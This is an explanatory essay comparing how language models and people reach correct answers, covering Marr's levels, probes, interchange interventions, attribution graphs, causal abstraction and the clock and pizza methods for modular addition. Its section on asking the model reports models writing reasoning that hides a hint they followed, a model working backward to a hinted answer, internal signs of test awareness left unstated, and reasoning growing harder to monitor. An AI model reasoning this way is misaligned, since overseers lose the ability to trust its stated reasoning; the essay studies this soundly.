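# Whether AI models that give the same correct answers as people compute them in the same way

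## What does it mean to reach the same answer by a different internal method?

Large language models are computer programs that take in text and produce text, one small piece at a time. People ask them the kinds of questions they would ask another person, such as what 36 plus 59 is, what the date will be in ten days, or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Each of these human-style questions has a conventional correct answer, and current models get many of them right. But a right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with people, because they have to infer people's thinking from the answers they record. Most of the concepts that researchers now apply to models come from that older work.

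Take the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One way to find it is to start at 1, add 2, add 3 and carry on up to 100, which takes 99 additions. Another is to notice that 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on all make 101, and that there are 50 such pairs, so the total must be 50 × 101. For the numbers from 1 to n this gives the formula n(n + 1)/2, which needs one addition, one multiplication and one halving. Both routes end at 5,050. (The pairing trick usually comes with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. Brian Hayes, who collected over a hundred versions of it for American Scientist's *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (2006), found that the account of 1856 on which the rest seem to depend mentions neither the numbers 1 to 100 nor the trick.)

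Both methods give the same answer to the original question, but someone who never saw the working could still tell them apart. For the numbers up to a million, repeated addition takes 999,999 steps, while the formula still takes three. A person who adds one by one and skips 37 gets 5,013, whereas a person who uses the formula and forgets to halve gets 10,100. If somebody removes 37 from the list beforehand, repeated addition still works, but the formula gives the wrong total unless its user corrects for the gap.

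A system's internal method is the set of representations and operations it uses to get from a question to its answer. A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later processing uses.

### Marr's three levels

The standard vocabulary for sorting such differences comes from David Marr, a vision neuroscientist who in 1982 set out three levels at which any information-processing machine has to be understood. His example was a supermarket cash register. An explanation at the computational level covers what the register does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in one pile or two, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition, whatever the machine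 is made of.

The algorithmic level describes how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to recognize powers of ten but not powers of two, binary does the reverse, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. With Arabic numerals, the familiar procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr wrote that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, in quite different hardware.

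A right answer is poor evidence about the algorithm because the levels constrain one another only loosely. Wrong answers are better evidence because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Evidence of this kind from experiments on human perception persuaded him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. They changed the algorithm but kept their theory of what the brain has to compute.

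*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models. The computational level describes the training objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers know this objective because they chose it, but the algorithm emerges in training. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. Counting the letters one by one should not be so much less accurate at 29. The result does not show what GPT-4 did instead, but it makes plain counting a bad explanation even of its correct answers.

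### Weak and strong equivalence

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence. A theory is weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the person's input and output, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm the person uses to get from one to the other. His example was arithmetic, which computers routinely do with binary codes and shift operations that schools don't teach.

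Dawson's cognitive science textbook *Mind, Body, World* (2013) requires strongly equivalent systems to share an architecture as well, meaning the basic operations from which they build their algorithms. By that definition, we can probably conclude without an experiment that language models and people are not strongly equivalent, since there is little reason to expect them to have the same basic operations. Pylyshyn's definition leaves the question open and is more useful here.

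Weak equivalence is stricter than it sounds. Dawson requires the two systems to produce the same output for every input, including the same mistakes. A test of a few hundred questions covers only a sample of those inputs, so a model and a person who both get full marks may still give different answers to the next question.

Pylyshyn pointed to three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence that can be gathered without opening the system up: the steps people report while they work, the time they take and the errors they make. In the experiment he cites most fully, Saul Sternberg had people memorise a few letters and then press a button to say whether a test letter was among them. Response time rose in a straight line with the number of memorised letters, as if people were checking them one by one. It rose just as steeply when the test letter was in the set as when it was not, which suggests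 that people ran through the whole set even after finding a match. The yes and no answers alone could not have shown this, and the participants had no sense of searching. Pylyshyn adds that disagreements about the finding persist.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an extreme case of right answers without reasoning. In this thought experiment, a very large and clever team lists every possible hour-long typed conversation between two parties in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would converse sensibly on anything, but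 Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because programmers thought of all its clever remarks beforehand.

Not everyone accepts this conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply by Hanoch Ben-Yami, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. Others doubt that such a machine could exist. One computer scientist defends behavioural tests in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) and rejects the possibility of such a machine in "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". The number of possible conversations supports this doubt. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are gibberish, but an hour of typing produces far more than twenty words.

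In a small domain, however, a lookup table is practical. There are 8,100 ways to pair one two-digit number with another, and a system could store every sum. For twenty-digit numbers there are nearly 10<sup>40</sup> pairs, which is far too many to store. So a system could answer 36 + 59 correctly by recall alone, but it could not get a long run of twenty-digit sums right that way.

Block thought that something could be intelligent without processing information as humans do. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. Denying them intelligence on that ground, he argued, would be "crude human chauvinism". His objection to the lookup machine is to the particular kind of process it uses. The Martian example shows that a process can differ from ours without being mindless, though whether understanding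 requires a human-like method is a further dispute.

Multiple realizability is the related claim that one mental state can have many physical bases. Hilary Putnam argued for it in the 1960s using the example of pain. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs have very different nervous systems, so if all of them can feel pain, then pain cannot be identical with one type of nerve activity. Critics reply that neuroscientists regularly generalise from one species' brain to another's, which would be odd if the physical bases varied so freely. Comparing models with people requires only a modest version of the claim, which is that running on chips instead of neurons does not by itself make a method different.

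### How a transformer turns text into an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Suppose the text is "The sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 is". Software first cuts it into tokens, and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer of the model then reads from these lists and adds to them. The running list at each position in the text is called the residual stream. A large model has dozens of layers or more.

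A typical layer performs two operations. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes two short lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies the current position's query, entry by entry, with the key at each earlier position and at the current one, and adds up the products to score each position. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 and adds to the current position a mixture of information from these positions in proportion to their weights. This lets the position of "is" pick up information from the "sum", the "1" and the "100". The second operation, a small feed-forward network, transforms the information gathered at each position separately. Both operations add their results to the stream at each position, so later layers can still use the results of earlier ones.

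After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. In a standard transformer, each run passes through the same number of layers however hard the question is, so timing evidence like Sternberg's has no direct counterpart within a single run. Models can spread longer work over many runs by writing out intermediate steps, which become part of the input to later runs.

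The numbers in the stream carry no labels, but researchers often find that a property of the text, such as being in French, corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers. The further the activity points in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property. Such a direction is called a feature. Finding features is the hard part. Anyone with access to a model can write down every multiplication it performs and still not know its method. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that researchers understand the substrate of these models very well but fail to predict many of their capabilities. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without some interpretation of what the numbers stand for, someone applying Marr's scheme can only call the lists of numbers "the representation" and the whole run "the algorithm", which is true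 of every transformer and so doesn't explain how any of them works.

### Grades of difference

The difference between how a model and a person work may be slight or deep. The slightest difference is in hardware alone. As Dawson notes, a logic gate can be made of water channels, electronic components or neurons and still do the same job in a calculation.

Systems can also code the same quantities differently. Dawson's example is a table of distances between cities in Alberta, which a statistical procedure can turn into a map containing much the same facts. Distances are quick to find in the table and slow to measure on the map, but compass directions are far quicker to get from the map. Systems that code the same facts differently can therefore differ in which questions they answer quickly, even if they can all answer every question eventually.

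Methods can also differ in their steps, as 99 additions differ from one multiplication, and in the concepts those steps involve. In some versions of the Gauss story, he pictures a rectangle n units by n + 1, cuts it along the diagonal and takes half the area. This gives the same formula as before, but it uses the idea of area, which repeated addition does not. A pupil who has that idea could go on to problems about shapes that a pupil who only adds would not connect with sums.

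These grades overlap, and whether two methods count as the same also depends on the level of detail at which they are described. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes several such levels. Stochastic gradient descent, for instance, is a learning procedure that can be implemented in many ways. The Adam algorithm is one of them, and each run of Adam fixes further details, such as the learning rate. By the same reasoning, two people who add the numbers one at a time, one from 1 upwards and the other from 100 downwards, share a method at one level of description and differ at the next. Geiger and colleagues count a system as implementing an algorithm when its parts can be mapped onto the algorithm's variables so that intervening on the parts has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables. A claim that two systems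 use the same method or different ones therefore has to specify the algorithm, which also sets the level of detail.

A claim that a model computes an answer the way people do also has to specify which people, because people use different methods. Hayes's essay in American Scientist describes three shortcuts for adding the numbers from 1 to 100. One folds the series into 50 pairs of 101, another writes it out twice in opposite directions and halves the total of 10,100, and the third multiplies the average, 50½, by 100. The three formulas are equivalent, but the reasoning behind them differs; folding, for example, needs an adjustment when the series has an odd number of terms. Hayes suspected that only a student with a computer or programmable calculator would ever make 99 successive additions. Pupils adding by hand would probably notice a pattern, since the units digits in a tall column add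 up to 45 repeatedly, and blocks of ten give 55, 155, 255 and so on. But a reader, Marshall Chao, wrote to American Scientist that his mother had taught him to make all the additions on an abacus, which took about a minute each time, and that he repeated the exercise until he got 5,050 every time.

People usually have several methods for the same kind of problem, and one person may switch between them, recalling 7 × 8 but working out 17 × 8. To show that a model adds in an unhuman way, researchers need to compare it with a particular human procedure, such as carrying from the right, and they need some evidence that people use that procedure on sums of the size being tested.

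## How can a model's internal method be found when its answers are right?

To compare a model's method with a human procedure, researchers first have to work out what the model does. They can read every number in a model while it answers and change any of them partway through, which no psychologist can do with a brain.

Suppose a model is asked how much three adults and four children pay to visit a museum where every ticket costs 2 dollars, and it correctly answers 14 dollars. It could have counted the people and multiplied, 7 × 2, or it could have worked out 6 dollars for the adults and 8 dollars for the children and added the two. Both methods give the same answer whatever the numbers, so we can't tell from right answers alone which one the model uses.

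### Probes

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a piece of information out of a model's internal activity. To look for the number of people, they would give the model thousands of museum questions, record the residual stream at the last word of each, and fit a formula that turns the recorded numbers into a headcount. The formula is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. If it gives the right headcount on new questions, the activity carries information about the headcount.

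The model may still not use that information, and it may not even have computed the headcount. If one direction in the stream represents the number of adults and another the number of children, a probe that weights the two equally will output 7 by adding 3 and 4 itself, even if the model never added them. More flexible probes can do more of the computation themselves, which makes their successes harder to interpret. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the headcount is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

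Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that some internal activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. One can check the other two directly by putting a wrong headcount into the model's internal activity and seeing whether it charges for the wrong number of people.

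### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention does this by copying part of the internal activity from one input into the run on another. Take the museum question above as the base. As the source, take a question about five adults and one child at a museum that charges 10 dollars a ticket, for which the answer is 60. The test then has three steps:

1. Run the model on the source question and save the activity at the place where the headcount is thought to be, for example part of the residual stream after layer 12.
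2. Run the model on the base question up to the same place and overwrite the activity there with the saved copy.
3. Let the model finish, and read its answer.

If the copied activity carries the headcount, the model now has six people and 2-dollar tickets, and should answer 12. That is the right answer to neither question, so it would be hard to explain in any other way. Other contents would lead to other answers:

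| What the copied activity carries | Calculation after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 7 × 2 | 14 |
| The headcount | 6 × 2 | 12 |
| The cost of the adults' tickets | 50 + 8 | 58 |
| The price of one ticket | 7 × 10 | 70 |
| The final total | 60 | 60 |

An answer of 58 would be evidence for the method that prices adults and children separately.

One pair of questions proves little, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model's output matches the hypothesis's prediction. If 930 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted answer, the accuracy is 93%. This figure depends on which pairs are chosen. When both questions involve seven people, for example, the hypothesis predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing counts as a success.

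A high score supports a claim about one variable, at one place in the model, on inputs like those in the test. It doesn't show how the model got 7 from 3 and 4. A low score is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place, or the model may have several circuits for the same task.

Looking in the right place is difficult because networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also takes part in coding other things. Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning which directions in the activity to swap. Its formula is

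h<sub>new</sub> = h<sub>base</sub> + R<sup>T</sup>(R h<sub>source</sub> − R h<sub>base</sub>)

where h<sub>base</sub> and h<sub>source</sub> are the lists of numbers from the two runs. Each row of R is a direction of length 1, at right angles to the other rows. Multiplying by R measures how far the activity points along those directions, and multiplying by R<sup>T</sup> turns the difference back into a change to the full list. Everything at right angles to the chosen directions stays as it was in the base run.

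Suppose there are two neurons and the chosen direction is (0.6, 0.8). The base activity is (5, 0) and the source activity is (0, 10). Along the chosen direction, the base measures 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the source measures 0.8 × 10 = 8. The difference is 5, so the formula adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the base, which gives (8, 4). The new activity measures 8 along that direction, the same as the source. Copying either neuron's whole value from the source would have given a different result.

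To find R, researchers start from arbitrary directions and adjust them until the model's outputs after the swap match the hypothesis as often as possible. The model's weights don't change. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that had learned to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where each pair's relation is either "same" or "different". Psychologists have used this task to test abstract thought in infants and other animals. An obvious algorithm judges each pair and then compares the two judgments. Researchers found no sets of neurons that matched the two intermediate judgments, but they found directions that did after rotating the activity in this way.

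### Attribution graphs

An interchange intervention needs a hypothesis to test, and for most questions nobody has a good one. An attribution graph can suggest one. It is a simplified map of which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular output.

To build an attribution graph, researchers first train a transcoder, a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. It receives the same input as the network it replaces and learns to produce the same output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers label these features by looking at the texts that activate them most. They then run the model on one prompt and hold its attention weights fixed at their values from that run. The influence of one feature on a later one is then its activity multiplied by a constant, and a feature's total input is the sum of these influences. Software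 can therefore draw a line for each influence, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

The transcoder never reproduces the original output exactly, so researchers add the difference back as an error term. Error terms influence later features, but they have no label and the graph doesn't show what produced them, so a large one leaves part of the computation unexplained. Researchers also hold the attention weights fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. A full graph has too many features and lines to read, so software prunes those with little influence on the answer. But many small influences can add up to a large one, and the pruned graph may leave them all out.

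Researchers train the transcoder to match the original's outputs, but it may produce them by different steps, which would make the two equivalent only in Pylyshyn's weak sense. They therefore suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful use of an attribution graph. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the final result was 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hinted 4, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to that answer.

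### When does a network implement an algorithm?

The swaps in the museum example rest on causal abstraction, the theory behind Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementing an algorithm. Write L for the network and H for the algorithm. One map, τ, translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers, the definition requires

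τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Both routes must give the same result. In the museum example, overwriting the corresponding part of the network and setting the headcount to 6 in the algorithm must both give 12.

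The definition allows researchers to redescribe the network's activity, for example by rotating it, before they match it to the algorithm. It matters how much redescription they allow, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if every reversible redescription is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activity in the network. A flexible enough redescription can then recover the input from the activity and compute whatever variables the algorithm needs, so the computing is done by the redescription, much as the probe did it when it added the adults to the children.

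Their experiments support this. In the task they used, a model reads text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". With flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the Pythia series, even though those models cannot do the task. A perfect score is therefore not evidence that a model uses the algorithm until we know how flexible the map was.

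Restricting the maps to linear ones, as distributed alignment search does, avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks code information linearly, which is not always true. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences non-linearly, although they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because linear maps may miss real structure, while unrestricted maps find structure everywhere. But they also found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, so a map's simplicity seems to reflect something the network has learned.

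Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition, but they think an algorithm that a network implements may still be a poor explanation of what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the two-judgment algorithm should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. They cite a similar finding for language models, in which researchers used only linear maps to locate the variables a model used for comparing prices. Locating these variables helped the researchers predict how the model would do when the currency changed from, say, Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. I think this is the right test for the museum case too. If the model really computes a headcount, the swap should still work when the visitors are pensioners and dogs.

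### Asking the model

Asking the model how it reached its answer would be much easier, but the explanation it gives afterward is also generated text and can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described its own addition incorrectly. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is more promising, because it becomes part of the input the model uses to generate the answer and so can influence it. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

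The usual test of faithfulness relies on hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, note its answer, say B, and ask again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's 2025 version of this test, according to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

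Later results depend heavily on which text researchers check and how they score it. *Lie to Me* (2026) separates the reasoning a model writes before its answer from the answer shown to the user. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Those figures come from keyword searches, which can count a passing mention as an acknowledgment. The same study also scored faithfulness in two ways, which gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

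Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue against this test because written reasoning has to compress a computation spread over many parts of the network, so it may leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the relevant reasoning texts did not mention the hint. Then they sampled many texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention it. With sixteen attempts, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of independent attempts would do about as well, and a user normally sees one attempt. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the options.

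Their other evidence is stronger. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, even though the reasoning had never mentioned the hint. They also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written steps, and found that steps that never mention a hint can still carry some of its influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) gives a possible explanation, which is that a hint slightly biases many steps without making any of them look illogical. The paper looks for where the bias enters by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points and comparing the answers that follow.

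There is a more basic reason to expect written steps to matter on hard problems. A model's layers can carry out only so many successive steps in a single run, so when a calculation needs more, the model has to write some of them down. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference between easy and hard problems inside Qwen 3-4B, a small Chinese model, as it judged whether requests for playlists were safe. They inserted a flawed step halfway through the model's reasoning and tracked its internal activity along a direction that separates safe requests from unsafe ones. The disturbance soon faded in easy cases but lasted for several steps in hard ones. However, they had defined hard cases as those in which flawed steps damaged the model's answers, so some lasting effect was to be expected.

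Even when a model's written steps affect its answer, readers may misjudge which ones matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from models' reasoning about school-level maths problems and recorded whether a given later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. People were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In one example, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depended on a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not on the sentence that had already given the distance. The test measures influence on one later sentence, though, not on the final answer.

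People can't reliably report their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an observer would.

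Barez and colleagues report a close parallel in models. Researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. We therefore can't learn a model's method from an inaccurate explanation, but the inaccuracy is poor evidence that the method is unlike a person's.

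### How much can researchers trace in current models?

Most of the internal methods that researchers have traced in detail come from small networks or older models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two leading groups have also moved away from trying to trace everything. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

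This is partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hard problems still force a model to write down its steps, but as models manage more within a single run, fewer problems are hard enough to require it.

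Researchers can learn a good deal from the internal activity of large models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not written this. The researchers checked these findings by other means, which is necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

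Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts present at a layer. To do this, it estimates how small changes in the layer's activity would affect later processing and averages these estimates over many positions in text. On the museum question, it might show "seven" in a middle layer, before the model produces 14. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*, as a preliminary finding, that a version of the lens that discards noisy estimates is more reliable at picking up the intermediate results a model uses. Like a probe's result, a readout of "seven" would suggest a hypothesis about the method, which a swap would still have to test.

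Some researchers are more hopeful about tracing whole networks. For years most of the field believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so it turned to substitutes such as transcoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the main evidence for this belief. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but 99 to 100% of them did after ordinary improvements to the architecture. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in language models can be described concisely and their activity predicted.

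Independent work supports this, with more modest results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Knowing what a neuron responds to is also not enough to identify the model's method. For example, finding a neuron that responds to groups of seven people would not show whether the model multiplies seven by the ticket price. The swap would show this, but outsiders cannot run it on a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

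## Can the same outputs come from different internal methods?

People can add the numbers from 1 to 100 in several ways and get 5,050 each time. Trained neural networks can also produce the same outputs by different methods, although researchers dispute how different the methods are in the best-known examples. Many of these examples come from modular addition, a small task that works like arithmetic on a clock. Addition modulo 12 means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, or 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12).

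The task is small enough for researchers to check a network's answer to every possible question. With a modulus of 59, which several of the studies use, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 questions. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest, so a network that has only stored its training answers will fail the test.

Some networks do store the answers at first. They get the training questions right and nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, their accuracy on new questions rises abruptly, which researchers call grokking. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had grokked modular addition and found that it placed the numbers on circles and added their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this method the clock and described a second one, which they called the pizza.

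### The clock and the pizza

Both methods begin by turning each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. On an ordinary clock face, w is 30°, so 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0).

The clock method adds the two angles. The total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. The network has coordinates to work with, not angles, so it needs the standard identities from trigonometry:

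cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 8 and 6 these come to 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of 2. The network then scores each possible answer c by how well its point lines up with the result:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the far side of the circle, scores −1. With 59 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.994, almost as high as the answer. Networks therefore use several circles that arrange the numbers differently. In one network that Zhong and colleagues studied, consecutive numbers were 17 places apart on one of the circles, so the right answer's neighbours scored −0.24 there. Numbers close together on one circle are far apart on another, so only the right answer scores well on all of them. Positions on such circles are called Fourier features,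 and language models also use them when they add.

The identities require the network to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies by weights that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with constant attention weights, which cannot multiply in this way, and it still learned the task.

According to their analysis, this network averages the two points:

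midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210°. The numbers 0 and 2 give the same answer, 2, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to work out which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

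Doubling the angle makes the two slices agree, since twice 210° and twice 30° are the same direction, 60°. The networks can do this without multiplication. Their neurons pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, so two of them together can compute an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 8 and 6, the simplest such method gives the point (0.32, 0.61), at about 63°, which is much nearer to 2 than to 1 or 3. Trained networks use a more complicated version. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every possible input, which shows what the layer computes but not how.

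The resulting score is the clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre:

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because every answer scores zero when two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, as 2 and 8 do. Their midpoint is the centre, which is also the midpoint of 1 and 7, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 10 from a sum of 8. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but some pairs come close. Using more circles solves the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly when they left it with only one circle, and all of them with six.

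A person would probably get 14 and subtract 12. Neither method includes that subtraction, because 14 and 2 are the same point on the circle.

### How did researchers tell them apart?

Both networks answered every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues looked for other differences that the two formulas predict. One is how a score responds to a slight change in the representation of either number. Adding 1 to either number in 3 + 5 raises the result by 1, but in 3 × 5, adding 1 to the 3 raises the result by 5 and adding 1 to the 5 raises it by 3. The pizza method depends only on the sum of the two points, so the same small change to either point should have the same effect on the score. The clock method multiplies, so the effects should generally differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the two effects were on a scale where 1 means identical. The network with constant attention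 scored 0.99 and the network with ordinary attention scored 0.33.

The researchers also checked whether the score for the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were. On a scale where 0 means distance explains all the variation and 1 means it explains none, the value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

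No one could have detected any of this from the final answers alone. But the scores could have revealed, without anyone examining the network's internals, that one network favored its answer less strongly for 2 + 30 than for 2 + 3. Psychologists similarly use response times to infer how people reach their answers.

To see what made training favour one method, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention. A setting between 0 and 1 fixed how much ordinary attention a network kept, and constant weights made up the rest. Networks with low settings tended to learn the pizza and those with high settings the clock, and the change between them was fairly sharp. In wider networks, which have longer lists of numbers at each position, the change came at a higher setting. Zhong and colleagues explain this by proposing that widening a network makes its ordinary layers more powerful but helps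 attention less, which favours the pizza because it relies on those layers. Some networks with settings in between may have used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

Networks also use methods other than these two. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles clean enough to be included in the comparison, and among networks with two to four layers, only 6% to 12% did. Many of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later work.

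### Are they really two algorithms?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They base the algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers meet each condition, but only 10 meets both.

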